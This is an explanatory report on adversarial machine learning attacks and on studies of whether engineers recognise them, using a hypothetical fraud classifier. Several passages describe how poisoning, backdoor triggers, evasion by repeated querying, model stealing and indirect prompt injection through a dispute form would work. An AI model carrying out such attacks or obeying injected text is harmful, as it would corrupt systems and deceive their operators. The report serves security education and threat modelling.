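# Can engineers without security training identify adversarial machine learning risks in their own systems, and what training helps?

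## What are the attacks, and what counts as identifying a risk?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit how a machine learning model learns or responds, and of defences against them. For example, a spammer can attack a filter without breaking into it, either by rewording an email until it gets through or by sending misleading mail so that the filter's next version treats spam as ordinary correspondence. Many of the engineers who build and run machine learning systems have no professional background in security. They are still well placed to identify these risks because they know where the training data comes from and who can send the model inputs, though whether they do so depends partly on what counts as identifying a risk.

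The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of these attacks. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies each attack by the stage at which it happens, the attacker's goal, and what the attacker controls and knows.

### The six attacks

A model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, write it as f(X, ω) = Y, where ω stands for the parameters. During training, a program adjusts ω until the outputs for the examples X fit their labels Y. The engineers then expect roughly right answers on inputs outside the training set. An attacker can change X or Y before training, change an input afterwards, or study the outputs without changing anything.

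Poisoning is tampering with training data or labels so that the trained model performs worse or behaves as the attacker wants. The simplest form is label flipping, in which the attacker causes training examples to be mislabeled. Ruining a whole model this way may require changing a large share of the data, and engineers will usually notice the drop in accuracy. Targeted poisoning changes the model's answers on a few chosen cases, and Vassilev and colleagues call it notoriously hard to defend against.

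A backdoor is a form of poisoning that makes the model give a chosen output whenever a chosen pattern appears. In the first published case, from 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training images and relabelled them. The trained classifier then put any image with the patch into the class they had picked. A backdoor is the only attack in the taxonomy that requires the attacker to act twice, first on the training data and again when presenting the pattern.

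Evasion alters an input so that a trained model gives a wrong output, without changing the model itself. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Researchers have made them with stickers on road signs and with printed eyeglass frames. An attacker can compute the alteration from the model's parameters or, without access to them, search for it by querying the model, which typically takes fewer than 1,000 queries with recent methods. Real attacks are often cruder. In one case study that Vassilev and colleagues cite, researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used tricks such as cropping, masking or blurring the images.

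Two more attacks work through queries and leave the model unchanged. Membership inference means working out from a model's outputs whether a given record was in its training data. Training minimises the model's error on the training records, so an unusually small error on a record suggests that it was one of them. One of the most widely used versions just compares that error with a fixed threshold. Model stealing, which NIST calls model extraction, means copying a model's function by querying it and training another model on the outputs. The copy can do the same job about as well as the original, though the two will not be identical.

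Prompt injection is text placed in a language model's input that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. It works because the model receives its developer's instructions and the material it has to process through the same channel. The injection is direct when the user types it, and indirect when a third party hides it in a web page or document that the model later reads.

*Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) shows each attack as an arrow from the step the attacker controls to the point where the attack harms the pipeline. The table lays out attacks similarly, but in words.

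| Attack | What the attacker touches | Where the effect appears | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Training data or labels | Outputs of the trained model, across the board or on chosen cases | A way to add or change some training examples |
| Backdoor | Training data, then an input | Outputs for inputs that carry the pattern | Training examples and inputs |
| Evasion | An input to the trained model | The output for that input | Inputs; knowing the model's parameters helps |
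| Membership inference | Queries only | Privacy of the people in the training data | Queries, outputs and the record in question |
| Model stealing | Queries only | A copy in the attacker's hands | Queries and outputs |
| Prompt injection | Text that a language model reads | The model's answers or actions | The input box, or a document the model will read |

### The attacks on one system

A hypothetical payments company runs a fraud classifier. The model takes the fields of a card payment (amount, time, merchant, delivery country, age of the account) and returns a fraud score between 0 and 1. The company blocks any payment that scores above 0.8. Merchants can send trial payments through a public interface and see the scores, and in practice anyone can register as a merchant. Each week the company retrains the model on the past year's real payments, labeling a payment as fraud if the customer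 reported a dispute and as legitimate otherwise. Trial payments never enter the training data.

Evasion is the attack that most clearly applies here. A fraudster can register as a merchant, send a trial payment, change the amount or the delivery country, and repeat until the score drops below 0.8. The fraudster's changes are limited because the altered payment still has to bring in money. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023) treats evasion as the critical risk for this kind of system.

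According to the same paper, poisoning a fraud model is difficult because outsiders generally cannot reach its training set, and even many fraudsters working in parallel would struggle to inject enough transactions to matter, given how many a production system handles every day. The point about access does not hold here, because customers supply the labels. Anyone with an account can dispute an honest payment, or open a second account, send suspicious-looking payments between the two and never dispute them.

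The volume argument is harder to dismiss. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of AI in finance, reports an experiment on insurance claims in which flipping 5% of the labels cut the model's recall, the share of frauds it catches, from 88% to 47%. If the payments company trains on 50 million payments, 5% means 2.5 million false labels. A fraudster probably doesn't need to do that much damage anyway. To get stolen cards past the model at one gift-card shop, the labels that matter are those on payments to that shop, perhaps a few thousand. Vassilev and colleagues note that the amount of poisoned data needed for such an attack is proportional to the size of the group it targets. So narrow poisoning still looks plausible at this company, even though wholesale poisoning does not. Weekly retraining adds to the risk. The real incidents in the NIST taxonomy (Microsoft's Tay chatbot, Gmail's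 spam filter, the malware service VirusTotal) all involved models that kept updating on material from outsiders.

The fraudster could also plant a backdoor, since they control both the payments that enter training and the ones that come later. The trigger might be an amount ending in 37 cents combined with a rare delivery country. The backdoor would probably not last, because once the fraudster uses it on stolen cards, the cardholders will complain, and the next rounds of retraining will include payments with this pattern labeled as fraud.

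Model stealing is a risk because the interface returns scores, which an attacker can use to train a copy of the model. The company might not mind the copy itself, but the attacker can test evasion attacks on it in private. Vassilev and colleagues observe that stealing a model is often a step towards other attacks. Weekly retraining helps a little because the copy goes out of date.

Membership inference, which tests whether a record was in the training data, is feasible here but would tell an attacker almost nothing. The company trains on every payment, so a positive result only confirms that a certain person paid through the company, and the attacker already needed the payment's details to run the test. If a model were trained on patients with a rare disease, a positive result would reveal that a person has the disease.

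Prompt injection does not apply because the system contains no language model. It would apply if the company used a language model to read the dispute reports and assign the labels. A customer could then write an instruction into the dispute form and poison the labels in the training set through prompt injection.

### Conventional attacks and benign failures

Someone who steals an employee's password and downloads the customer database has attacked the payments company without involving the classifier. Conventional security covers attacks like this, which are not specific to machine learning, and Vassilev and colleagues leave them to other taxonomies. The two categories can overlap, since a thief with the same password could also poison the classifier by editing the labels. The remedies differ more clearly. The company can cancel a stolen password, but evasion doesn't require a bug in the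 code, and most of the known defences are supported only by experiments, not by proof.

Models also fail without being attacked. One cause is data drift, a change over time in the inputs a model receives. In December, for example, customers spend more, at odd hours and in unfamiliar shops, and the fraud classifier performs worse. Grosse and colleagues classify benign failures like this as safety problems and failures caused by an attacker as security problems. Engineers often confuse the two.

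An attack and ordinary drift can produce identical symptoms. A rise in disputes over legitimate payments may come from a fraudster with fifty accounts or from customers who have forgotten what they bought. The usual response to drift is to retrain on fresh data, but if the attacker supplies some of that data, retraining gives them another chance to influence the model. Vassilev and colleagues describe this problem in industrial plants, where operators retrain their attack detectors on data from the running plant to keep up with drift. An intruder can use the retraining period to feed in signals that make a later attack look normal.

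### Five abilities

An engineer at the payments company who says "someone could poison our data" has identified something, though not a great deal. Identifying the risk in full takes five abilities:

1. Knowing that the attack exists.
2. Locating its entry point, here the dispute form.
3. Judging whether an attacker has the access: who can file a dispute, and how many accounts one person can open.
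4. Ranking it against the other risks, such as evasion through the public interface.
5. Confirming it by a test, for instance by retraining a copy of the model with a few thousand false labels on gift-card payments and counting the frauds it then misses.

Even experienced people can list many threats while judging access and priority poorly. In *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019) asked two small teams from the automotive industry, seven people in all, to find conventional security threats in the design of a system for updating vehicle software from a phone. The researchers counted a threat as correct only if the team had put it in the right place, had found a realistic attack scenario or a concrete vulnerability, and had stayed consistent with its own assumptions. One team listed 27 threats. The researchers accepted 12 and rejected the other 15 because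 the team had not worked out how the attack would happen. One rejected entry read: "We can lose the credentials. The phone can be hacked." The other team began with the most valuable assets and listed only 13 threats, but all were correct and 8 were high-priority, compared with 4 for the first team. Two teams are too few to settle which method is better.

Judging access matters because it varies so much between systems. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) asked practitioners what their own systems expose. Of the participants, 32.8% reported that outsiders could send queries and see the outputs, while 25.1% reported that outsiders had no access to data, queries, model or outputs. An engineer in the second group may be right to dismiss model stealing. Few participants reported that outsiders could access training data, so the payments company, whose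 customers write its labels, is unusual. Engineers can make this kind of judgement with the help of an attack tree, a diagram that breaks an attack into the conditions that must hold for it to succeed.

### Scoring an engineer against an expert list

If experts first draw up a list of the threats to a system, researchers can mark an engineer's answers against it. Recall is the share of the experts' threats that the engineer found. Precision is the share of the engineer's answers that are correct. (Engineers use the same two measures for classifiers, which is where the 88% and 47% above come from.) Suppose the experts list eight threats to the fraud classifier:

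| Threat on the expert list | Entry point | Engineer's result |
|---|---|---|
| False disputes over honest payments | Dispute form | Found |
| Suspicious payments between the attacker's own accounts, left undisputed | Real payments | Missed |
| Backdoor pattern in undisputed payments | Real payments | Missed |
| Evasion by trial and error | Public interface | Found |
| Evasion by splitting one theft into many small payments | Real payments | Missed |
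| Model stealing | Public interface | Found |
| Membership inference | Public interface | Found |
| Tampered code in the training library | Weekly retraining | Missed |

The engineer names six threats, the four marked as found and two that are wrong. One wrong answer is prompt injection, which has no target in this system. The other is poisoning through trial payments, which is wrong because trial payments never reach the training data. Recall is 4/8, or 50%, and precision is 4/6, or 67%. Both figures are necessary because someone who lists every attack in the NIST taxonomy at every point in the pipeline will have excellent recall but very low precision, while someone who names only evasion will have perfect precision despite missing other threats.

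Researchers in conventional security have used this kind of scoring for years. In *Inspection Guidelines to Identify Security Design Flaws*, Tuma, Hosseini and colleagues (2019) gave three master's and three doctoral students the design of a home monitoring system and a checklist of 19 kinds of flaw. The experimenters had listed 48 flaws in the design, and they counted an answer only if both the flaw and its location matched their list. On average, 92.6% of the flaws a student reported were correct (precision), and the student found 50.4% of the flaws on the list (recall).

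Precision is sometimes lower. In *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022), students looked for threats using STRIDE, Microsoft's method of checking each part of a design against six categories of threat, such as spoofing and tampering. Precision was 0.40 and 0.43 for the two variants, meaning that more than half of the reported threats were wrong. The original experiment, which used larger teams, had precision of 0.62 and 0.58.

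A score of this kind depends on the quality of the experts' list, because an engineer loses marks for finding a real threat that the experts overlooked. The 2019 experimenters re-checked their list of 48 after the first round to make sure it was correct. The marking rules also affect which abilities the score covers. Requiring the right location tests the second ability, and requiring a realistic scenario partly tests the third, but a paper exercise leaves out the fifth because nobody carries out an attack.

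Most studies of machine learning engineers measure what people report about their own knowledge and concern, rather than their ability to identify risks. Grosse and colleagues asked 139 practitioners how much they knew and how relevant they found each attack. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) includes questions on how relevant respondents think security is to machine learning. Bieringer and colleagues came closer to studying the skill itself by having 15 practitioners describe and draw their own pipelines and talk through possible threats. Interviews like these show how people think, but they don't measure recall, the share of a system's risks that someone identifies.

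Engineers' concern about an attack can be a misleading measure of whether they can identify the risk. One engineer at the payments company might rate poisoning five out of five and never think of the dispute form, while a colleague might rate membership inference one out of five for the right reason. Confidence can mislead too. In *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis*, Tuma and Mbaka (2022) planned an experiment to measure it separately from performance. Computer science students would search a system design for threats and estimate their own precision and recall on a five-point scale, and the researchers would compare the students' results with an expert analysis. Tuma and Mbaka expected women and men to do equally well but women to rate their own work lower. If they are right, men would score higher than women on a survey of confidence but not on a scored exercise.

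## Do machine learning engineers know these attacks and test for them?

Most of the evidence on what machine learning engineers know about these attacks comes from four studies published between 2020 and 2023. A quarter of the participants in one study, and nearly half in another, had never heard of the attacks they were asked about. Few of those who had heard of them tested their own models. These findings describe engineers at the time of the studies, none of which lists prompt injection among its attacks.

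### What engineers had heard of

For *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations, 18 of which had more than 1,000 employees. At each one they spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security, who were sometimes the same person. All 28 organisations considered the security of their AI systems important to the business, but only 5 reported working knowledge of adversarial machine learning. One security analyst, who worried mainly about phishing and malware, said adversarial machine learning "looks futuristic".

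The interviewers then went through a list of eleven attacks and asked which one would hurt the organisation most. Poisoning came first with 10 votes and model stealing second with 6, while adversarial examples got 2. (The published votes add up to 29, although each organisation had only one.) One financial technology firm cited Microsoft's Tay chatbot to explain its worry about poisoning. The organisations voted after hearing the attacks described, so the votes don't show whether they would have thought of these attacks on their own.

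*I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems* (Boenisch, Battis and colleagues, 2021) reports an online survey of individuals, run between July and October 2020. Of the 1,471 people who opened the survey, 94 completed it, and 83 practitioners remained after the researchers excluded students. (*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* gives the number as 72, but the original paper clearly reports 83.) The questionnaire named and briefly explained four attacks: poisoning, evasion, impersonation, and model inversion (reconstructing training data from a model). More than half of the participants had heard of attacks like these, and 24% had heard of none of the four.

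The researchers also calculated an awareness score. They drew up a list of 4 attacks and 14 defences from a pilot survey in which 41 practitioners and 32 students described threats and defences in their own words. They used factor analysis, a method for finding a hidden quantity behind a set of related answers, and kept 13 of the 18 items. Then they rescaled the results so that the least aware participant scored 0 and the most aware scored 1. The median was 0.389, and Boenisch and colleagues describe awareness as relatively low.

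The average score alone doesn't show that awareness was low. Factor scores average about zero in any group, and these ran from −1.55 to 2.21, so rescaling them to run from 0 to 1 had to put the average at about 1.55/3.76, or 0.41. That number depends on how far the two most extreme participants were from the average, so a much better informed group could have had the same one. Firmer evidence is that 24% of participants had heard of nothing they were asked about.

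The score is more useful for comparing participants. It rose with years of experience in machine learning (a correlation of 0.36), and people who developed their own models or tools scored higher than people who only applied existing ones. Neither education level nor company size made a significant difference. Of the 83 participants, 65% called securing their models important or very important, but participants' ratings of importance had almost no correlation with their awareness (0.07).

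Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I’m a stats guy*, took more care not to attract people already interested in security. They hired 21 data scientists and engineers through the freelancing platform Upwork, using a job advertisement that didn't mention security or privacy, and paid each $89 for a 90-minute interview. The participants had 1 to 14 years of experience and worked on systems such as sales forecasts, speech recognition and image classification. The interviewers first asked participants about their training and current projects, to see whether they would mention security unprompted. They then asked about general security, and finally whether participants knew of adversarial machine learning and could explain it.

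Nearly half of the participants did not know of adversarial machine learning. One data scientist, who built a system for summarising contracts, knew about security "at data level" but had never heard of security problems in the model itself. Some of the others confused the term with generative adversarial networks, a technique in which two models train against each other to produce realistic data. These people would have appeared aware in a tick-box questionnaire.

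### What came to mind without prompting

Recognising an attack from a description is easier than thinking of it. Grosse and colleagues began their anonymous survey of 139 practitioners with an open question about the most pressing security challenges in their daily work with AI, and named specific attacks only later. The largest groups of respondents were machine learning engineers (24%), machine learning researchers (21%) and data scientists (20%). About 130 people answered the open question, and two of the study's researchers sorted the answers by topic. An answer could count towards several topics.

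| Topic | Mentions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 52 | "data leak" |
| Conventional security | 35 | "user access control" |
| Attacks on machine learning | 21 | "data poisoning" |
| Security in the organisation | 20 | "convincing stakeholders of the risks" |
| Privacy | 16 | Complying with data protection law |
| Machine learning in general | 10 | "concept drift" |

Of the 21 mentions of attacks on machine learning, seven were of poisoning, three of evasion and one of model stealing. The true total could be higher, because many answers about data were vague. "Data leak", for example, could mean membership inference or an ordinary breach such as a lost laptop. Still, 21 is low for a question explicitly about AI security, in a group where 40 people reported knowledge of adversarial machine learning.

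Participants who didn't mention an attack may still have known about it. One participant wrote that conventional attacks "still seem to be most prevalent" and that poisoning and evasion were less so. That is a judgement about priorities, and it was probably right at many companies. The participants' own experience supports this judgement. Asked whether anyone had circumvented their AI systems, 24 said yes, but only five of their descriptions fitted an attack on machine learning, three of them evasion and two poisoning. In two of the evasion cases, both involving autonomous vehicles, the participants doubted that anyone had acted on purpose.

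### What engineers tested and monitored

Practice lagged behind awareness. Of the 25 organisations that gave Kumar and colleagues a usable answer, 22 did not secure their machine learning systems and said they lacked the right tools. (The paper's introduction gives a different count from its findings, with 25 of 28 organisations lacking the right tools.) Only six organisations, all large companies or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to the problem. Many security analysts assumed that the algorithms in popular software such as TensorFlow and PyTorch already resisted attacks. The researchers suspect that this assumption comes from conventional software, where analysts expect a large company to have tested its libraries before publishing them.

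Boenisch and colleagues also found that conventional protections were more common than defences specific to attacks on machine learning. Up to half of their participants had used measures such as access control and cleaning of the training data. Very few had used differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no single training record has much influence on the result. Few had used adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data so that the model learns to handle them. For each of the four attacks, between 10% and 20% had practical experience, though the paper is inconsistent about whether this meant defending against the attack, as in the questionnaire, or carrying it out, as in the results. About half of the participants had heard of TensorFlow Privacy, the best known of the eight security and privacy libraries in the survey, and few had used any of the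 eight.

Only one of the 21 participants in Mink and colleagues' interviews had proactively evaluated a model for these attacks. Some of the others worked with security teams that ran penetration tests, in which testers try to break into a system, but these tests covered the infrastructure around the model. Nobody monitored a running model for attacks, though several tracked accuracy or changes in the data. Several others did no monitoring at all.

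### Why ordinary tests miss the attacks

All the engineers in these interviews used automated evaluation, usually measuring precision, recall, F1 and AUC. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), so a fraud classifier with 80% precision and 88% recall has an F1 of 0.84. AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen fraudulent payment a higher score than a randomly chosen legitimate one. Engineers calculate all four measures on a test set of examples they kept out of training.

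The trouble is that such measures describe how the model does on inputs as they normally arrive, while an attacker picks the input. The difference is easiest to see with accuracy. If xᵢ is a test payment and yᵢ its correct label, then:

- ordinary accuracy is the share of test payments for which f(xᵢ) = yᵢ;
- accuracy under attack is the share for which f(x′) = yᵢ for every x′ that an attacker could make out of xᵢ.

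A classifier can't catch more frauds under attack than it catches on the unaltered test set, because the attacker can always leave a payment alone. It can catch far fewer, and how many fewer can't be worked out from the test-set result. Suppose a payments company has two versions of its fraud classifier. Both catch 880 of the 1,000 frauds in the test set and raise the same number of false alarms, so they have the same F1. An engineer then writes a program that takes each fraud the model caught and changes the amount, the time and the delivery country, with up to 1,000 tries per payment. One version might still catch 700 frauds and the other only 90. The company would have had no reason to prefer either version before running that program.

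A backdoor is even harder to detect with the usual metrics. In the earlier example, the trigger was an amount ending in 37 cents combined with a rare delivery country. Perhaps 20 payments in a test set of a million match it. The tampered model passes all 20 as legitimate, and since nearly all of them are, its accuracy doesn't noticeably drop.

Poisoning can corrupt the test itself. Companies often make a test set from a random part of the data they have collected, so false labels end up in both the training and test sets. If a fraudster has sent suspicious payments between two accounts and never disputed them, the test set lists those payments as legitimate. A model that flags them then scores lower on the test than a worse model that has learned to let them through.

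Membership inference and model stealing don't require the model to give wrong answers. Membership inference relies on the model's unusually small error on its training records, which the test set doesn't contain. A high F1 score doesn't protect against model stealing, and it makes the model more worth copying.

Some participants also tested their models by hand. One data scientist told colleagues to enter any input they liked and promised "a treat if you can break the model". Others tried negative numbers, very large numbers, unusual formats or complicated sentences. This is good practice, and Mink and colleagues accept that it may sometimes expose a weakness an attacker could use. But strange inputs mostly reveal bugs, such as a program that fails on a negative amount. A fraudster wants a payment that looks normal, say 180 dollars at noon instead of 200 at midnight, and can search for one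 by repeatedly changing the details and keeping the changes that lower the model's fraud score. A few colleagues entering examples by hand for an afternoon will test very few of these payments.

Monitoring for accuracy can also miss attacks. One engineer compared current data with data from a month earlier, which could reveal large-scale poisoning, and an unusual number of queries might reveal that someone is copying the model. But a few dozen altered payments among millions would barely change either measure, and an alarm based on falling performance goes off only after the attack has done some damage.

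### Whom the studies reached

None of the four studies drew a random sample of engineers, and several of the likely biases make awareness look higher than it was. Boenisch and colleagues acknowledge that people interested in security and privacy had more reason to finish their survey, because it was unpaid and its topic was announced at the start. Grosse and colleagues recruited partly in online communities for practitioners, including one devoted to the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, software for testing models against these attacks. Nine people they contacted looked at the questionnaire and declined because they felt they knew too little or found the topic irrelevant, so at least some of the missing answers would have come from people with low awareness. The 139 participants also included 35 academics without industry experience.

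The organisations in Kumar and colleagues' interviews were probably also better prepared than most. None were start-ups, their machine learning programmes were relatively mature, and 22 of the 28 worked in security-sensitive fields such as finance, healthcare and cybersecurity. Bieringer and colleagues' 15 interviews included smaller companies, but the participants were highly educated. According to *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), an earlier version of the same study, 9 of the 14 who gave their background had a PhD.

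The Upwork interviews avoid self-selection by topic, but freelancers may have less contact with a company's security staff than permanent employees do. The participants were also young (23 to 37) and mostly male, and there were only 21 of them. Even in a random sample of that size, finding nobody who monitored for attacks would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 13%. Mink and colleagues say they are not generalising, and their interviews are better evidence of how engineers miss these risks than of how many do.

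All of this evidence relies on self-report, which is a weakness. Boenisch and colleagues, for instance, did not check whether people who said they knew an attack actually did. The interviewers discovered the confusion with generative adversarial networks only because they asked people to explain what they meant. Engineers around 2020 to 2023 were probably less aware of these attacks than they reported in surveys.

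### Has awareness risen since?

Nobody seems to have asked comparable engineers the same question at two different times, so there is no direct evidence on whether awareness has changed. The older studies can't be combined to show a trend either, because each defined awareness differently.

| Study | What counted as awareness | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues, 2020 | The organisation reports working knowledge | 5 of 28 |
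| Boenisch and colleagues, 2021 | Having heard of at least one of four attacks, with an explanation provided | 76% |
| Grosse and colleagues, 2022 | Reporting knowledge of the field | 29% |
| Mink and colleagues, 2023 | Knowing of the field when an interviewer asks | Just over half |

*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* came out in 2026, but it uses an older survey of only 12 professionals, some of whom the researchers recruited at a conference for women in cybersecurity in 2023. Nine of the 12 had worked in security. Of the eight with experience of neural networks, four saw potential security issues in convolutional networks, which engineers commonly use for images. The group is too small and specialised to tell us much about engineers in general.

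Official surveys are larger, but they cover businesses' practices and don't test what engineers know. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology has commissioned two. For the *AI Cyber Security Survey* (2024), interviewers phoned 350 businesses in January and February 2024, of which 239 were using AI and the rest planned to. Among the users, 40% had security practices specifically for AI, 47% had none and 13% were unsure. For the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), interviewers spoke to 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025. In that survey, 24% had practices for managing the risks of AI, 38% planned to introduce them within a year and 31% had no plans to.

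The drop from 40% to 24% is mostly due to a change of denominator. The newer figure covers businesses that were using AI, adopting it or only considering it. On a similar basis, about 96 of the 350 businesses in the 2024 survey had practices in place, or 27%. Current users made up about 68% of the group in both surveys, so 27% and 24% are the fairer comparison. That comparison is still rough, because the 2024 survey covered selected sectors, deliberately included more medium-sized and large businesses, and did not weight the results to correct for this. The newer survey uses random probability sampling, according to DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026 technical report*, and aims to represent UK businesses of every size. The two figures don't show a rise, but they don't rule one out either.

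These practices may also have little to do with adversarial machine learning. In 2024 the interviewers asked businesses that had or intended to have AI-specific practices what those practices were. The most common answer was that the person didn't know (29%), followed by firewalls (27%) and not sharing personal data with third parties (19%). A firewall filters network traffic, so it wouldn't stop a fraudster who registers as a merchant and sends trial payments through the public interface. Many of these businesses weren't building models. ChatGPT was the most common product among the AI users, and only about a fifth of those using machine learning had developed it in-house. The interviewers spoke to the person responsible for cyber security, who in a small firm might be the office manager.

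Public statements from the largest companies suggest that attacks on AI systems still get limited attention. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined 539 documents, collected in early 2026 from 200 of the world's largest listed companies, to see which of 24 AI risks each company acknowledged. Of the 100 largest, 32% acknowledged none. Attacks on a company's own AI systems were not among the five risks that made up over half of all acknowledgements. One of the five was "weapons & cyberattacks", but that category refers to people using AI to attack others. Companies can have good reasons to keep quiet about their weaknesses, so the engineers who run a model may be quite familiar with a risk that the annual report omits.

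## How well do engineers judge the attacks on their own systems?

An engineer who can explain evasion attacks may still misjudge who could carry one out against a particular model. The most detailed evidence on such judgements comes from a 2022 study in which Bieringer and colleagues asked 15 practitioners at European companies with fewer than 200 employees to draw their own machine learning pipelines and say where an attacker might strike.

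### The drawing interviews

The interviews took 40 minutes on average and used a shared online whiteboard. (The paper gives their dates as April to July 2019 but attributes the online format to the pandemic, so one of these details must be wrong.) Participants first described a project they were working on, then drew its pipeline and talked through the security problems that might arise at each step. The interviewers only then showed them short descriptions of evasion, poisoning (including backdoors) and membership inference. Participants said whether each attack was relevant to their project and, if so, added it to the drawing in another colour.

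This order separates what participants thought of themselves from what they recognised. Five of the 15 did not mention attacks on machine learning until the interviewers brought them up. Two researchers labeled the transcripts and drawings independently and agreed fairly well. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.71 for the transcripts and 0.85 for the drawings. The researchers never inspected the systems, so they could tell whether an answer made sense as an account of the attack but had to take the participant's word for everything else.

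### Attacks mistaken for break-ins

Several participants assumed that an attacker would have to break into the company. One, who worked on a healthcare product, thought evasion would require knowing how the company deployed its model "and which keys we use". A colleague at the same company thought membership inference was possible only "if you break in". A third participant thought an attacker would have to get past Google's cloud infrastructure to poison the data, although the poisoned data would have arrived as ordinary user uploads.

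The answer about keys is partly right if the healthcare software accepts only requests that carry an access token. An outsider would then need a token, so guarding the tokens makes evasion harder. But anyone who holds a token legitimately can still send altered inputs.

One participant made a different mistake about the word "backdoor", saying the only way to install one would be through Python modules that were "somewhat wicked". In the participant's drawing, the word points at those modules. In conventional security a backdoor is a hidden way into a program, so Bieringer and colleagues attribute the misunderstanding to the ambiguous term in their questionnaire. The participant had still found a real risk. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* reports that 88.8% of the practitioners surveyed used open-source code to develop their models. A tampered library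 can change the order of the training data or the model's starting parameters. However, checking the modules would not reveal a pattern hidden in the training images.

Participants also failed to notice protections they already had. Thirteen of the 15 named a conventional defence, such as encryption or passwords, and the other two mentioned no defence. Eight described something that makes attacks on machine learning harder, often without seeing it that way. Three, for example, had people checking the system's work for reasons unrelated to security. Two others knew that such checks also hinder an attacker, and one of them explained that the company did not "blindly trust feedback from the user". A person who reviews new training examples can catch false labels whatever the review is for. But a company that thinks of the review as quality control might drop it to save money without knowing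 that this makes poisoning easier.

Bieringer and colleagues counted anything that makes an attack more difficult as a defence, including retraining, which helps against poisoning only if the new data is clean. Nine of the 15 participants believed they had working defences in place, but nobody tested any of them.

Some answers were too vague to judge as right or wrong. One participant who worked in cybersecurity replied, when asked to specify a threat, "It's like everywhere. Internal threats, external threats."

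### What the participants saw well

Attack research usually deals with one model in isolation, while the participants tended to describe a whole workflow. Eleven of the 15 described their project as a sequence of steps, six described several models or pipelines, and five showed how the machine learning fitted into a larger product. This knowledge helps in judging an attack, because an engineer who knows that one model's output feeds the next can work out whether a manipulated input has to cause errors in both models or whether an error in the first will spread to the second.

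Participants could also point to the step where each attack would begin. One marked both ends of the pipeline, explaining that a competitor could corrupt the labeled data and that a customer might "ask a lot of questions to the API", the interface for querying the model. Another drew a data injection attack as three arrows, each leading from one component to the next. The researchers had not expected anyone to draw an attack with a starting point and a target.

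The same person could judge one attack well and another badly. A computer vision specialist who reported no training in security or adversarial machine learning correctly described model stealing, saying that somebody could send the company 100,000 images, "collect all the results and try to build a model from that." The specialist also acknowledged that people might try to abuse a community feature where users uploaded images, but said poisoning was "not really a concern" because the company had not seen much of that yet.

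How reassuring it is to have seen no attack depends on how likely the company is to notice one. Suppose half of all such features face a poisoning attempt. If companies notice nine attempts in ten, a company that has seen nothing has a 9% chance of having been attacked (0.05/0.55). If they notice only one in ten, the chance is 47% (0.45/0.95), barely below the original 50%. None of the 21 participants in the interviews by Mink and colleagues monitored their models for attacks, so the second case is probably closer to the truth.

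### Two misjudgements in detail

Mink and colleagues describe two such errors in enough detail to check the reasoning. One engineer worked for a data science contractor that made its models available through an open interface. When asked which attacks were concerning, the engineer named adversarial examples, but thought they could happen only "on the backend of our company", if an intruder gained enough access to modify its data.

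Trial and error through the open interface is enough to evade the model, just as trial payments are enough for a fraudster. An attacker with backend access would hardly need an adversarial example, because they could overwrite the model's answers. The engineer knew that outsiders could use the interface but was wrong about what evasion requires.

The other participant was a data scientist and manager in banking. The organisation had trained models on sensitive financial data to predict property prices and credit scores, and clients could submit inputs and see the predictions. This participant worried mainly about data breaches and believed the security team would also be "a first line of defense" against attacks on the models.

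A security team can keep out people without accounts, but clients have accounts, and a client's attack looks like ordinary use. Suppose the price model is typically 8% off on properties outside its training data and 2% off on properties in it. A client who knows the confidential sale price of a house could enter its details and compare the prediction with that price. If the prediction is within 1%, the bank probably had that sale on file. One such match is weak evidence, and because the client already knew the price, they learn only that the owner has probably dealt with the bank.

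Mink and colleagues slightly overstate the risk when they conclude that an untrustworthy client could extract data unless the organisation used defences specific to machine learning. Membership inference reveals little if a model is about as accurate on new records as on its training records, and an ordinary query limit slows many attacks. The participant's confidence was still misplaced, because it rested on a security team whose job is to keep intruders out.

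Towards the end of each interview, Mink and colleagues defined adversarial machine learning and gave several examples. Some participants then formed the same wrong ideas about how much access an attacker needs and which defences work, and it took a detailed discussion to correct them. The researchers do not report how many people this happened to.

### Reasons for concern and for dismissal

The anonymous survey of 139 practitioners by Grosse and colleagues shows a wider range of reasoning, though in much shorter answers. Participants read a two-sentence description of each attack that didn't name it, rated the attack's relevance on a four-point scale, and explained their rating in their own words. The table gives the main reasons for low ratings. It includes only labels on which both researchers agreed, and a dash means the reason was not among the main ones for that attack.

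| Reason for low relevance | Poisoning | Evasion | Membership inference | Model stealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can't reach the data or the model | 14 | 11 | 3 | 7 |
| The attack doesn't matter for this use | 9 | 10 | 10 | 13 |
| Attackers lack the motive or ability | 8 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| A defence is in place | 10 (5 of them human checks) | 4 | – | – |
| The attack is hard to carry out | 3 | 3 | – | 4 |
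| There is nothing worth taking | – | – | 9 | 3 |
| *People who gave a reason* | *51* | *49* | *45* | *40* |

Many of these reasons for dismissing attacks are good. A participant who wrote "we don't offer API's to our models" was probably right to dismiss model stealing, and membership inference reveals little when the training data is public. Another participant dismissed model stealing because the models would run on customers' devices, where an attacker could read them anyway. That is correct, but an attacker who has a model's parameters can also evade it more easily.

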